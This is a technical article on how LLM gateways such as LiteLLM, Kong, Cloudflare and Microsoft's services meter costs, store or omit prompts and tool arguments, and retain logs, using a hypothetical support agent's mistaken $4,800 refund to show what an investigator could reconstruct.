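LiteLLM's budget documentation describes reservation as refusing any request that would not fit in the remaining budget. The notes for version 1.101.0 suggest that when a request did not fit, the proxy previously reduced the reservation to whatever was left and let the request run. Version 1.101.0, which LiteLLM (2026) released on 14 September, refuses a request if its worst-case cost exceeds the remaining budget, but only if the operator turns on "fail-closed" budget enforcement. Other installations are unaffected, so they presumably still reduce the reservation.

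Suppose the support agent's key has $0.10 left, and the agent's software allows up to 8,000 output tokens on the first call. The proxy calculates the worst case as follows:

(1,200 × $3 + 8,000 × $15) ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.0036 + $0.1200 = $0.1236

This is more than the key's $0.10, so the proxy refuses the request with error 429. The model would have written 80 tokens and the call would have cost $0.0048, so $0.10 was enough for 20 such calls.

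The shop could solve this by lowering the output cap. With a cap of 1,000 tokens, the worst-case cost is $0.0186 and the call goes through. The highest cap that $0.10 can cover is 6,426 tokens. Removing the cap would raise the worst case to about $0.24, because the proxy would base its estimate on about 16,000 output tokens.

Without the fail-closed option, the proxy would reserve the remaining $0.10 and forward the call. An 80-token answer would fit within that amount, but an 8,000-token answer would put the key $0.0236 over its budget. The operator has to choose between allowing occasional small overruns and refusing calls that would almost certainly have stayed within budget.

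The option also makes the proxy refuse a request when failures in the gateway's own storage keep it from confirming spending through either Redis or the database. A refusal can, however, interrupt an agent partway through a task. If the shop's budget ran out between the two calls, the payment system would already have sent the customer $4,800, but the agent couldn't write the message about it. *Agent libOS* similarly says that its own accounting can't undo an action that has already taken effect outside the system.

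### The fields that metering needs

The tasks in this section determine what a billing record must contain. The table lists what a gateway must keep for each task, either in a log row or a running total.

| Task | Information the gateway must keep |
|---|---|
| Price a call | Model and deployment, token counts by class, time |
| Charge it to someone | Key, user or team, and the cost |
| Enforce a budget | Key, user or team; model; cost; time |
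| Enforce a rate limit | Key, user or team; number of requests and tokens; time |
| Balance load | Deployment, number of requests and tokens, time |
| Avoid charging twice | Request identifier |

Together, these make six items: a request identifier, the time, the key or other account charged (a stand-in for the caller), the model and deployment, the token count for each class, and the cost.

A gateway that kept every past price could leave out the cost field and recalculate the cost from the other fields, but storing it is easier and protects old charges from later mistakes in the price list. A session cap also requires a session identifier, and a search fee requires the number of searches. Real gateways keep more than the minimum, as LiteLLM does in its spend table, but the core fields are similar across products. Mozilla.ai promises token counts, costs and metadata for every request in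 the announcement of its own gateway, *Control LLM Spend and Access with any-llm-gateway*.

The table omits the payload because metering uses it only to count tokens. The gateway needs the text to estimate the input tokens before it forwards a request. If a stream breaks off without usage figures, the gateway could count the tokens in the part of the answer it has already passed on. In both cases it can discard the text after counting. PayPal's gateway produces its operating statistics in a similar way. A separate service receives copies of requests and responses, extracts the figures and does not store the content.

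Resolving a billing dispute rarely requires the text either. When a LiteLLM operator's figures differ from the provider's, the documentation recommends comparing the time ranges first and then the token classes, before looking for a fault in the logging, formula or prices. A customer would need the original text only if they doubted the token counts and wanted to recount them.

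## 2024 to early 2025: the spend table and what it kept

In January 2024, LiteLLM's developers began storing a row for each model call in a table in the proxy's own database, LiteLLM_SpendLogs. At first, each row included the full text of the prompt and answer as well as the call's cost. The developers stopped storing the text about a week later and brought it back in January 2025 as an option, which operators still have to turn on in 2026.

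### The first spend table

LiteLLM added the spend table in version 1.18.4, through pull request 1498. NewReleases' *github BerriAI/litellm v1.18.4*, a copy of the release notes, describes it as a table for operators who use virtual keys and lists its main contents as the key, date and time, model, spend, messages and response. A screenshot in the notes is dated 18 January 2024.

LiteLLM's proxy already had a function that calculated the cost of a finished call and added it to the totals for the user and the key. The pull request made this function also insert a row in the spend table. The developer of One API seems to have tied logging to charging in the same way.

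The function calculated the cost of a call before it wrote anything to the database. If the calculation failed, the function logged a debugging message and stopped, so the application could receive an answer to a call that had no row in the spend table. The table also had no column for a status or an error message.

The rows that did reach the table contained much more than a bill requires. Their 14 columns covered all six items that metering needs, as well as the request settings, the conversation and the model's response. If the shop's agent had used this version, the rows would have contained the refund amount and the payment system's reply, as Helicone's full copies would.

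NewReleases' *github BerriAI/litellm v1.18.12* reproduces a sample row from the same week. The row contains a question to a Cohere model, "what llm are you-444", along with the 31-token reply and the cost of $0.0000725. Storing everything also exposed the virtual key. The proxy hashed the key in the column meant for it, but the metadata column contained the original request's headers with the key in plain text, so anyone who could read the row could have used it.

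### Out after a week, back after a year

Version 1.19.0 came out within days. Safety CLI, a service that checks Python packages for known vulnerabilities, reproduces the release's list of changes, which includes Ishaan Jaffer's "[Fix] SpendLogs stop logging messages, response in SpendLogs". A screenshot in the list is dated 24 January 2024, so the table had contained the text for about a week. The word "fix" suggests that the developers had come to see storing the text as a mistake, but their reason is unknown.

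LiteLLM continued to send messages and responses to outside logging tools by default. According to its logging documentation, operators can turn this off, and the proxy tracks spending either way. LiteLLM's own database had the opposite default, so a team that relied on the spend table had only the figures, while a team that had connected Langfuse could still read its prompts there.

During the rest of 2024, most changes to the spend table's row concerned costs. According to the history of the file that builds the row, LiteLLM's developers fixed cost tracking for tags and speech recognition in June, added details such as cached tokens in September, and added the provider's name in December. The main exception was the caller's IP address, which they added in July and could also help an investigator. An undated early version of LiteLLM's table has separate columns for input, output and total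 tokens, which makes token counts easier to add up.

The text of messages and responses returned to the spend table on 17 January 2025, almost exactly a year after the table first appeared. The developers were building a page in LiteLLM's dashboard where operators could look at individual calls. Dholakia and Jaffer announced in *v1.59.0* that they had added messages and responses to the table, but did not mention that it had once contained them. Operators had to opt in with the setting `store_prompts_in_spend_logs`. Otherwise, LiteLLM filled both columns with an empty pair of braces.

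In the first version of the new page, the server returned an empty list if the setting for storing text was off, even though the table had a row with the cost and token counts of each call. The developers evidently expected people to open the page to read conversations. The page now shows rows without the text.

Less than a week later, the developers fixed a fault in which one malformed row could stop all spend tracking because the proxy kept trying to save it. They changed the proxy to drop the bad row and continue. This is sensible for accounting, since losing one row does much less harm than losing all of them, but an investigator might need the dropped row.

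### The rows that the refund would leave

The table below shows what LiteLLM would record in its spend table by default for the two model calls in the refund example. It combines the columns in the January 2025 code with those in LiteLLM's current sample row, and omits tool fields added later. Prices are again $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

| Column | First model call | Second model call |
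|---|---|---|
| Request ID | The ID of the first response | The ID of the second response |
| Call type | Chat completion | Chat completion |
| API key | A hash of the support agent's virtual key | The same hash |
| User and team | The owner of the key and the owner's team | The same |
| End user | Empty, unless the application names the customer | The same |
| IP address | The server that runs the agent, if available | The same |
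| Start and end time | When the first call began and ended | When the second call began and ended |
| Model group | The model that the application asked for | The same |
| Model, provider and address | The deployment that answered | The same, unless the proxy switched |
| Input tokens | 1,200 | 1,350 |
| Output tokens | 80 | 40 |
| Total tokens | 1,280 | 1,390 |
| Spend | $0.00480 | $0.00465 |
| Cache hit | No | No |
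| Tags | The name of the calling software, plus any labels from the application | The same |
| Metadata | Status, cost details and a copy of the model's price entry | The same kinds of data |
| Messages | Empty | Empty |
| Response | Empty | Empty |

An investigator could learn a little more than the cost from these rows. The second call had 150 more input tokens than the first. The first answer was 80 tokens long, which suggests that the second call continued the same conversation and that the application must have added the other 70 tokens in between. Those 70 could be a tool result or a short message from the customer. Neither row contains the order number or the $4,800.

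LiteLLM's *Getting Started with UI Logs* says that most of the metadata column is usually the model's entry in LiteLLM's price list, about 7 KB of text that the proxy copies into every row. The entire text of the first call is about 5 KB, at roughly four characters per token. By default, LiteLLM would therefore omit the call's prompt and answer but store a longer text about the model and its prices.

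Those sizes are for short calls. A coding agent that sends 50,000 tokens per call would produce about 200 KB of text each time, far more than the price entry. LiteLLM's guide to deleting logs uses an estimate of about 2 KB per row, so the database may also compress the entry. The copied prices might help someone check an old charge, but according to the documentation, no LiteLLM feature reads them from stored rows. Operators can exclude the price entry and keep the other metadata.

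When an operator turns on prompt storage, LiteLLM stores the text of both calls and masks passwords and keys whose format it recognizes. The operator can still exempt a single key or a whole team. If the support team were exempt, its calls would leave rows with the cost, tokens and identity but no text. A key can't override its team's exemption, and an application can't turn storage back on for its own requests. These rules protect confidential conversations well, but an investigator can't assume that a proxy with storage on has text for every agent.

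### Other defaults at Kong and Cloudflare

Kong, which sold a gateway for ordinary web services before it added one for language models, separates figures from text in a similar way. Kong's *AI 監査ログのリファレンス* ("AI audit log reference"), the Japanese documentation for version 3.8 of its gateway, sets out a standard format with three kinds of data:

| Part of the entry | Contents | In version 3.8 |
|---|---|---|
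| Usage | Input, output and total tokens; cost; average time per output token | Standard |
| Meta | Model requested, model that answered, provider, plugin and response time | Standard |
| Payload | Text of the request and response | Optional |

Kong calls this an audit log, but without the optional payload the AI part of the entry is much closer to a spend record.

Kong's log format can show more than one model call for a single request because its AI features are plugins that an operator can combine, and each plugin logs its own usage. In Kong's sample entry, one plugin uses a Cohere model for 48 tokens at a cost of 0.0038, and another uses a model on Azure for 145 tokens at 0.0012. If Kong logged only the total cost of 0.0050, an investigator would not know that a second model had handled the request.

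The format also has fields for Kong's semantic cache, which can reuse a stored answer when a new request is similar enough to an old one. The entry records that the answer came from the cache and how long it took to fetch. It has no field for the earlier request that produced the answer, so if a customer received a reply meant for somebody else's question, the log entry would not show which request it came from.

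Unlike LiteLLM, Cloudflare's gateway stores the text of requests and responses by default, according to Cloudflare's *Log AI Gateway request metadata without storing payloads* (2026). If the application turns this off with a header, the gateway records only the token counts, model, provider, status code, cost and duration, which is close to what LiteLLM keeps by default. Cloudflare sold the first version of its gateway largely on cost control, but an investigator could find the amount of 4800 in its default logs.

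Cloudflare's option has a drawback in investigations. The application decides for each request whether the gateway stores the text, so a developer could leave an agent's conversations out of the log without changing the gateway's settings. In LiteLLM, the operator makes that decision for the proxy, a team or a key.

### Totals that no longer need the rows

By early 2025, the spend table had grown so large that the queries behind the dashboard's charts could slow down requests to the models. LiteLLM's *Using at Scale (1M+ rows in DB)* gives this as the reason the dashboard stopped showing usage once the table passed a million rows. LiteLLM advised operators to export their logs and analyse them elsewhere. As an optional last step, they could stop writing rows to the database.

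LiteLLM solved the problem in *v1.65.0-stable*, from around the end of March 2025, by adding a separate table of each user's daily totals. The dashboard could then draw its charts without scanning the individual rows. LiteLLM's *What is stored in the DB* now also lists daily totals for teams, organisations, tags, end customers and agents.

A daily total shows who is spending the money, but it hides individual calls. The refund conversation would add two requests, 2,550 input tokens, 120 output tokens and $0.00945 to the support team's day. If the agent had 500 conversations of that size, they would add up to 1,000 requests and about $4.73. Nobody could tell from these figures that one conversation had gone wrong, or when it took place.

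By August 2024, LiteLLM's settings included disable_spend_logs, which let operators "turn off writing each transaction to the db". The setting also briefly stopped the new daily totals, until the developers separated the two in *v1.65.4 stable* because "they're unrelated". A company can now have complete charts of its spending without keeping a row for any call in its LiteLLM database, although it can still send details of each call to an outside logging tool.

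The dashboard's counts of successful and failed requests originally came from the spend table too. They fell to zero if an operator turned off logging to that table or the database was unavailable. In 2026, with LiteLLM's *v1.97.0*, the developers moved the counting to the part of the proxy that receives web requests and gave it its own table. The new counts may not match the number of spend rows, because one request from an application can leave several rows if the proxy tries more than one deployment.

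Budgets already used running totals, so with these changes the proxy can do most of its everyday work without the individual rows. Operators still need them to examine a particular call.

LiteLLM's advice on moving to a new database fits this division. To avoid downtime, operators must copy the tables for keys, users, teams, team membership and budgets. Copying the spend table is optional, and LiteLLM recommends it only for those who want historical data in the dashboard. This does not show that LiteLLM considers the history worthless, only that the service can run without it. But a company that copied only the required tables would have working keys and budgets and no record of earlier calls, unless it kept the old database.

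### Deleting rows by age or size

LiteLLM deletes spend rows on a schedule only if the operator configures it to. A company that keeps the default can look up the refund years later, as long as its database has room. LiteLLM also keeps the rows when an administrator resets everyone's spending to zero, "for Auditing Purposes", which presumably means checking past charges.

However, the documentation recommends deleting rows regularly to keep the database fast. The example in LiteLLM's *Maximum Retention Period for Spend Logs* sets the proxy to delete them after seven days. That may be long enough to notice a sudden increase in spending. But if the shop discovered the missing $4,752 when it closed its books at the end of the month, the rows for the refund could already be gone. Seven days is also much shorter than the six months that the EU AI Act will require for the logs of high-risk systems.

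A second rule deletes rows when the table becomes too large. LiteLLM added it because a surge in traffic can fill a disk before any row reaches the age limit. In LiteLLM's example, deletion starts when the table and its index of tools exceed 180 GB, and removes the oldest rows first until the two total less than 20 GB. At the default pace of 500,000 rows a day, or about 1 GB, this would take more than five months, so LiteLLM advises operators with a large backlog to raise the limits that set this pace.

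With a size limit, the amount of history kept depends on how busy the gateway is. A faulty agent that made millions of calls could fill the table and push out rows from before the fault, which an investigator might want for comparison. Both rules select rows for deletion only by age, so to preserve the evidence of one incident, an operator would have to copy its rows elsewhere or suspend deletion.

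According to the guide, a gateway that logs millions of rows a day can fill the table with hundreds of gigabytes in a month. Deleting single rows does not immediately free disk space. Operators can therefore partition the table, normally by day, and LiteLLM drops each partition once everything in it has passed the age limit, which is much faster than deleting rows one by one.

Rows that still exist can also be hard to retrieve. LiteLLM's *v1.100.0* limits one of its spend-log endpoints to the 10,000 most recent rows. LiteLLM's guide gives the example of a deployment that adds five million rows a day, where 10,000 rows cover about three minutes. An investigator looking for last month's refund would have to search another way, such as by querying the database directly.

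### Refused requests

LiteLLM normally adds a row with a cost of zero to the spend table when it refuses a request. If an agent's software keeps retrying after the agent's budget has run out, it can add a great many of these rows, one for each attempt.

Operators can prevent this with a setting that stops the proxy from recording requests it refuses before choosing a deployment. The setting covers refusals for invalid or expired keys, spent budgets, unknown models, models the caller may not use, and requests the proxy can't read. These refusals then appear in neither the spend table nor the daily spending totals. The proxy still records provider errors, rate-limit errors and requests that a guardrail (an automatic check on content) blocked.

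LiteLLM's stated purpose in not recording refused requests is to keep a client with an exhausted key from creating "millions of zero-spend rows". This loses little for billing, because nobody owes anything for a refused request, but the missing records would matter to a security team. Hundreds of attempts with invalid keys may mean that someone is guessing keys or has stolen an old one, and an agent that repeatedly asks for a forbidden model may be faulty or under someone else's control.

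The separate table of request counts still includes these refusals, grouped by date, category and route. The shop could see that an unusual number of requests had failed on a certain day, but not which key or user they came from. It would have to look for that in the proxy's other logs, if it had kept any.

The setting could also mislead someone investigating the refund. If the support agent's budget ran out between its two model calls and the proxy did not record refusing the second call, the spend table would contain only the first. The investigator might conclude that the agent had stopped after one step, when it had issued the refund and then tried to continue.

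### What the AuditLog table records

LiteLLM's database also has a table named LiteLLM_AuditLog, which records who changed the proxy's configuration and what they changed, such as teams, users or models. It does not record the actions that agents take through their tools.

The shop could use this table to answer some questions about how the agent got its access. If someone had moved the agent to a different team or added a new model the day before the refund, an entry could show who did it. The refund itself would leave no entry, because it changed nothing in LiteLLM. A manager's decision to let the agent refund up to $100 would also leave no entry, unless someone had entered that limit as a setting in the proxy.

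Many installations do not have even this record. LiteLLM has turned on the audit log by default only since *v1.99.0* in 2026, and only for customers with an Enterprise licence. Other operators still start with the audit log off and the spend table on, so a new installation would record what the agent's model calls cost but not who had changed the agent's budget.

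## 2025 to 2026: tool calls, their arguments and their outcomes

LiteLLM's spend table has one row for each model call, but a tool call spans two rows. The first model call contains the request for the tool, and the next contains the result. The tool runs in between, outside the gateway. By 2026, LiteLLM and Microsoft offered gateways that could also carry the traffic between agents and their tools. These can record much more of what an agent does, although an operator often has to take extra steps to keep the results.

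### The refund between two model calls

In the refund example, a gateway that handles only model traffic takes part in four of the five steps:

1. The agent's software sends the customer's message and the description of the refund tool. The gateway forwards them to the provider.
2. The model answers with a tool call, which contains the tool's name, the order number and the amount 4800. The gateway passes this back to the agent's software. So far it is only text, and no money has moved.
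3. The agent's software runs the refund tool, which contacts the payment system. None of this traffic goes through the gateway.
4. The agent's software adds the tool's result to the conversation and sends everything to the model in a second request. The result reaches the gateway for the first time, as part of the input text.
5. The model writes its message to the customer, and the gateway passes it on.

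The gateway can't check what happened in step 3. The agent's software might run the call as the model wrote it, correct the amount first, wait for a manager's approval, refuse the call or run it twice. The software also writes the second request, where it may shorten a long result to save tokens, and a faulty program could report a success that never happened. A gateway that stores payloads therefore has a copy of what the software sent the model, which is usually, but not always, what the payment system returned.

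The agent does not always send a second request. If the shop's developers had programmed it to send a fixed message after every refund, it would not need to call the model again, and the refund's result would never reach the gateway.

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for the data that programs record about their own operation, and many gateways can export their logs in its format. Its *LLM call examples* include one in which a user asks about the weather in Paris. The call uses 47 input tokens and 17 output tokens, and ends with the finish reason "tool_calls". This finish reason shows that the model requested a tool, but not which tool or for which city. The tool's name and arguments are in the model's output message.

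OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommend recording the token counts but make the messages opt-in. A developer who follows the recommendations and opts in to nothing would record the count of 17 tokens but not the word "Paris".

Rows without any text still narrow down when the refund happened, because it must have come after the first model call ended and before the second began. If those times are four seconds apart, an investigator can search the payment system's records for that interval. But a busy shop may have issued several refunds in those four seconds, and the rows don't include the order number that would identify the right one.

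### Refunds of $48 and $4,800 in the spend table

Suppose the agent had correctly asked for 48 instead of 4800. If 48 takes one token fewer to write, the two versions compare as follows, at the same $3 and $15 per million tokens as before:

| | Correct refund | Mistaken refund |
|---|---|---|
| Amount in the tool call | 48 | 4800 |
| First call, input and output tokens | 1,200 and 79 | 1,200 and 80 |
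| Second call, input and output tokens | 1,349 and 40 | 1,350 and 40 |
| Cost of both calls | $0.009432 | $0.009450 |
| Status of both calls | Success | Success |

By default, LiteLLM's spend table would contain everything here except the refund amount. The mistake adds less than two thousandths of a cent to the cost of the model calls. An investigator couldn't use even that difference, because models vary their wording from one run to the next, and one extra word to the customer would change the cost by more. A correct refund of $4,800, to a customer who had sent back most of the order, could leave exactly the same figures as the mistaken one.

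The status is no more informative. LiteLLM's *StandardLoggingPayload Specification*, which describes the data LiteLLM passes to logging tools after each call, defines "success" as a completed request to the model and "failure" as a failed one. It has no separate status for a tool that failed or did the wrong thing. The next table applies these definitions to five ways the refund conversation could have gone.

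| What happened | First model call | Second model call |
|---|---|---|
| The tool refunded $48 | Success | Success |
| The tool refunded $4,800 by mistake | Success | Success |
| The payment system refused the refund, and the agent told the customer | Success | Success |
| The tool refunded $48, but the provider failed to answer the second call | Success | Failure |
| The agent's software blocked the refund and stopped | Success | No second call |

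The only failure in the table is from a conversation where the refund went through correctly. Someone looking for bad refunds by searching the log for failures would find that conversation and miss the one that cost the shop $4,752.

LiteLLM has a separate status for guardrails. It shows whether a guardrail let the content through, flagged it, blocked or changed it, failed, or did not run. A guardrail with a rule about amounts could have stopped the mistaken refund, because the model's answer passes through the gateway before the agent's software runs the tool. Without such a rule, the guardrail's status would also have been "success", which here means that it found no violation.

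Providers charge for some built-in tools, such as web search, and LiteLLM's cost breakdown has an entry for these charges. The shop runs its own refund tool, and the provider charges nothing for it, so the refund would not appear there.

### Tool calls that pass through the gateway

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol through which agents discover and call external tools. A program called an MCP server provides the tools. The agent's software requests a list of tools from the server, then calls one by sending its name and arguments. The server runs the tool and returns the result.

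If the agent's software sends these requests through a gateway, the gateway can observe part of step 3. It receives the tool's name and arguments, can check whether the caller may use that tool, passes the call to the MCP server, and returns the result. It can then record the time of the call, the server's response, and the arguments that the agent's software sent, which may differ from those the model wrote.

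The gateway still cannot log what the MCP server does after receiving a call. If the shop's server converts currencies or retries a payment that seems to have failed, that happens in the server's own traffic with the payment system. Tools that the agent's software runs directly, such as a function in its own code or a command on the same computer, also bypass the gateway. An operator who wants a complete log has to make sure the agent can reach its important tools only through the gateway.

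### LiteLLM's record of an MCP call

LiteLLM's specification includes a record for MCP tool calls, which forms part of the metadata for a logged call. Here it is with the mistaken refund filled in, assuming that the shop offers its refund tool through an MCP server called "payments":

| Field | Required? | The mistaken refund |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | Yes | issue_refund |
| Arguments | Yes | The order number and the amount 4800 |
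| Result | No | The payment system's reply, if the shop has added code to record it |
| Server name | No | payments |
| Full tool name, with the server | No | payments/issue_refund |
| Address of the server's logo | No | An image for LiteLLM's dashboard |
| Cost information | No | The price per call, if the shop has set one |

The required arguments are much more useful than the spend row. An investigator who found this record would have the order number and the amount, 4800, and could compare that amount with the customer's request.

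The log is less certain to include the tool's result. According to the specification, custom logging hooks fill this field. Hooks are code that an operator writes and LiteLLM runs at a set point, so an operator who has not written one can expect to find the call without its result. In the refund example, an investigator could not then tell from the record whether the payment system had paid the $4,800 or rejected it.

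Setting a price takes much less work. The operator can give each MCP server a default price per call and override it for individual tools. In LiteLLM's example, searching for documents costs $0.02 and fetching one costs $0.01. If the shop charged its support team $0.02 for each refund, 500 refunds would add $10 to the team's bill, including $0.02 for the mistaken one.

The specification covers what LiteLLM sends to logging tools, but LiteLLM's own spend table can hold less. For example, logging tools were already receiving the email address of a key's owner in version 1.106.6, but the spend table has stored it only since version 1.109.0. If LiteLLM fails to build the record for a call, the logging tool may receive no record of it. A team that relies on tool arguments for investigations should therefore make a test call and check where the arguments end up.

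It also has to connect the tool call to the model calls around it. LiteLLM has a trace identifier for model calls that belong to the same overall request, and a session identifier for a whole conversation. It fills in the session identifier only if the operator has turned on a setting for correlating requests. Without a shared identifier, an investigator would have to match the refund to the model's request by time and arguments, which is difficult when many agents use the same tool at once.

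### Tool-call tracing in version 1.81.6

Early in 2026, LiteLLM's developers redesigned the dashboard page for individual calls. The *v1.81.6* release notes present "tool call tracing" as the main new feature. An operator can open a call in a side panel, see its tools in a structured layout instead of searching through raw text, search for error messages, and follow an agent's activity across a session. The developers recommend the feature for debugging failed tools and tracing multi-step agents.

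This view could make the refund mistake easy to spot, because it would show the amount of 4800 next to a conversation about an item that cost $48.00.

This almost certainly works only if the operator has turned on prompt storage. The notes do not state this condition, but they say the view gives access to request and response content, which the spend table leaves out by default. The same release let administrators change the storage setting from the dashboard and see whether it was on, which suggests that the developers expected users of the new view to need that setting.

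An administrator who turns storage on after discovering the missing money will see the arguments of later refunds, but those of the mistaken refund are lost unless an outside logging tool kept them. LiteLLM's specification also has a field that can point to a copy in cloud storage. For calls that go through MCP, the separate tool-call record might also contain the arguments, if LiteLLM kept it for that call.

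### Tool logs in Microsoft's gateways

Microsoft made Azure AI Gateway generally available in November 2026, as InfoQ's *Azure AI Gateway Reaches General Availability as a Standalone Service* (2026) reports. The service handles both models and MCP tools. It grew out of Azure API Management, Microsoft's older gateway for ordinary web services, which still has its own AI features.

According to an earlier InfoQ (2026) report on the August preview, companies can connect tools to the new gateway in three ways. They can give it the address of an MCP server, supply a formal description of an existing web service, or choose from built-in connectors to more than a thousand commercial applications. In each case, the gateway turns the service's operations into tools. A shop could therefore give its agent a refund tool without writing an MCP server.

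*Notes of the week* (Baeke, 2026) lists the controls in the released version, including budgets, token limits, and lists of tools that agents may or may not use. The tool lists apply to whole tools, so the shop could forbid its agent to issue refunds, but it could not use a list to allow a $48 refund and block a $4,800 one. The gateway exports its logs and metrics in OpenTelemetry's format to Microsoft's monitoring service or to others such as Datadog and Splunk. InfoQ described the preview's export as token metrics.

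Rios (2026) tried the service for *A closer look at Microsoft Foundry AI Gateway* and was most struck by a policy that limits each caller's estimated spending. Rios found no equivalent in API Management. The gateway also keeps traces of individual requests.

Microsoft has published a detailed list of fields for MCP calls through API Management. The new gateway may well record similar ones, since it comes from the same product family, but the two are now separate services. For API Management, Microsoft lists these among the data on each tool call:

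| Information | When API Management records it | The mistaken refund |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | By default | The refund tool |
| MCP session | By default | An identifier for the agent's session |
| Name and version of the client | By default | The agent's software |
| Duration | By default | How long the tool took to answer |
| Success, and any error | By default | Success, no error |
| Arguments | With payload logging turned on | The order number and the amount 4800 |
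| Result | With payload logging turned on | The payment system's reply |

The default entry is better evidence than a pair of spend rows because it records that somebody called the refund tool and when. An investigator could use it to count the refunds an agent had attempted in a day, but could see the amounts only if the shop had already turned on payload logging for that MCP server.

Microsoft leaves payload logging off because arguments and results can contain prompts, customer data or secrets. It advises operators to turn on logging only for the servers and environments that need it, and to filter out sensitive values before using it widely. This precaution is reasonable for a tool that looks up medical records. For a refund tool, the amount and order number reveal fairly little about the customer, so a shop could log those and filter out the rest.

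The documentation also gives operators five sample queries, which list recent tool calls, rank clients by number of calls, measure how long each tool takes, chart each tool's error rate, and retrieve the arguments and results for a tool that creates price quotes. Only the last one needs payload logging. The error-rate query counts calls that did not succeed, so the $4,800 refund would count as a success and make the refund tool look slightly more reliable.

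Operators can add their own information to the log with a policy, a small set of instructions that the gateway runs on each request. But Microsoft warns them not to read the response in a policy, because MCP servers stream their responses and reading the stream would break it. The shop therefore could not use a policy to copy just the refunded amount from the payment system's reply into the log.

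API Management could log tokens before it could log tool names. A workshop from Azure Samples, Microsoft's collection of example projects, describes the logs available no later than April 2026. The table for model calls recorded input and output tokens and the model's name. Logging of MCP tool names and sessions was still under development, and in the meantime operators had general web traffic records, with details such as the caller's address and the response code.

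Microsoft's *Log token usage, prompts, and completions for LLM APIs* lists calculating usage for billing as one purpose of model logs, and inspecting prompts and answers for debugging, auditing and evaluation as another.

An agent may have been active even if the gateway's log is empty. Rios had expected that connecting Microsoft's model service to the gateway would block direct calls to the models, but a client with the right permissions could still make them. An MCP server that accepts connections from outside the gateway could presumably be called directly too. To prevent direct model calls, Rios recommends removing the applications' own permission to call the models or putting the model service on a private network. The gateway's private networking was still in preview in November 2026.

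### A survey of how agents log their work

Researchers have built many logging systems for agents, most of them inside the agent's own software. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) survey this work in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*. They collected 117 candidate papers from five digital libraries, then filtered the list and added some recent papers by hand to reach 90 core studies. They sort the studies by whether they mainly deal with creating, organising or analysing logs.

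For the first group, the survey compares 16 approaches on ten yes-or-no criteria. Three concern where in the system the logging takes place, two concern how it works, and the remaining five concern what goes into the log:

| Criterion | An example from the refund |
|---|---|
| Execution context | The support agent's state and its links to other agents |
| Inputs and results | The amount 4800 and the payment system's reply |
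| Runtime metadata | The times, token counts and cost |
| Reasoning | Any explanation the agent recorded for the amount |
| Permission information | The agent's authority to issue refunds |

An approach that records only identifiers, times or a status does not meet the criterion for inputs and results. A default LiteLLM spend row and a default API Management entry do not meet it, because they have runtime metadata but no inputs or results. LiteLLM's MCP record has the inputs, and an operator can add the results with a hook.

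Wang and colleagues find that existing approaches commonly keep inputs, outputs, runtime metadata and execution context, while fewer keep reasoning or permissions. Their comparison does not show how many approaches track tokens or cost, because timestamps alone are enough to meet the criterion for runtime metadata. Some approaches record both content and cost. For example, one system in the survey, for agents that write code together, keeps the prompts and the model's answers as well as the cost of each stage.

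Agent logs therefore normally include arguments and results, at least in research. The survey excluded industrial documentation that lacked enough technical and empirical detail, which limits the comparison with gateways. A research prototype also has fewer conversations to store than a company's gateway, and probably fewer customers whose data it must protect.

The difference is also technical, because software inside the agent has direct access to the tool's arguments and results. According to Microsoft's tracing documentation, the company's tools for building agents can record both, so a shop that used them might find the 4800 in its traces even if its gateway had kept only token counts. A smaller group of approaches in the survey intercepts traffic from outside the agent, at a gateway or another boundary. Wang and colleagues note that records made this way usually contain less information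 about the agent, and that few approaches combine inside and outside recording.

A gateway's record is useful to an investigator because it is independent of the agent. If a fault in the agent's software caused the overpayment, the same fault might have affected the software's own log. A gateway that had carried the call would have its own copy of the arguments.

None of the ten criteria covers whether a log confirms that an action had its intended effect. The closest approach in the survey is AgentSight, which uses probes in the operating system to monitor an agent's traffic with models and its effects on the computer. If a coding agent deleted a file, a system like this could record both the deletion and the agent's report of it. If an agent issued a refund, the system would presumably record a connection to the payment system but not the movement of money inside it.

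### Requests, results and real changes

A log can hold a requested action, a returned result, or evidence of an actual change. In the refund example, each comes from a different place:

| What the log holds | The mistaken refund | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Requested action | A call to refund 4800 on the order | The model's answer, or the MCP call |
| Returned result | A message that the refund succeeded | The tool's reply |
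| Verified change | $4,800 left the shop's account | The payment system's ledger or a bank statement |

In the example, all three match, so an investigator with any one of them in full could work out the rest. They can also differ. If the agent's software had blocked the refund, a log of the model's answers would contain a request for a $4,800 refund that the shop never sent. If a payment system accepts refunds at once and completes them later, a "success" reply might be for a refund that the bank rejected the next day.

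A demonstration that Baeke describes shows how a result can hide a second action. To show that an agent could recover from a crash, the developers of Pydantic AI, a toolkit for building agents, stopped a program in the middle of a refund. A second copy of the program took over, reused the saved results of the three finished steps, and ran the interrupted refund a second time.

If the shop's payment system had already sent a $48 refund when the first program stopped, the second attempt would bring the customer's total to $96. The model would receive only the second attempt's result, so its reply to the customer would mention one refund. The spend rows would look like those of an ordinary conversation. A gateway that carried the tool traffic would probably have a record of two calls with the same arguments and no reply to the first, which would at least give an investigator a reason to check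 the account.

Baeke advises making such tools idempotent, meaning that repeating a call has no further effect. The shop could give each refund its own number and have the payment system ignore any number it had already paid. The log would still contain two calls, but only $48 would leave the account. An investigator who added up the requests would then overestimate the loss, as might one who added up the replies if the payment system returned "success" both times.

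To establish what changed, someone has to check the system where the change happened. The shop could compare its refund calls with the payment system's ledger every night and flag calls without a payment, payments without a call, and amounts that differ. This is easiest if the gateway keeps the tool's result, which normally includes the payment system's reference number for the refund. With only the tool's name and the time, the shop would have to guess which payment belonged to which call.

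Even this comparison would not have caught the original mistake. The agent requested $4,800, the payment system reported success, and $4,800 left the account, so the gateway's log and the ledger would match. To find the error, the shop would have to compare the payment with the price of the returned item, which is in its order system.

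## 2025 to 2026: who paid and who acted

After finding the $4,800 refund, the shop would want to know which agent issued it and for whom. A gateway that charges for model calls already identifies every caller in some way, because it has to assign each charge to an account. As agents spread, LiteLLM and other vendors added identifiers for agents and sessions, often to break down costs in more detail. An investigator can use these identifiers too, but has to know where each one came from.

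### Keys, owners, end users and tags

LiteLLM's spend row identifies the caller by the virtual key's hash, owner and team, an end-user value, and any number of free-form labels called tags.

| Value in the row | Who supplies it | Does the gateway check it? | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the virtual key | The caller, by presenting the key | Yes, on every request | The caller had a copy of the key |
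| Owner and team | The operator, when setting up the key | It looks them up from the key | Which accounts the operator linked to the key |
| End user | The application, in the request | No | What the application wrote |
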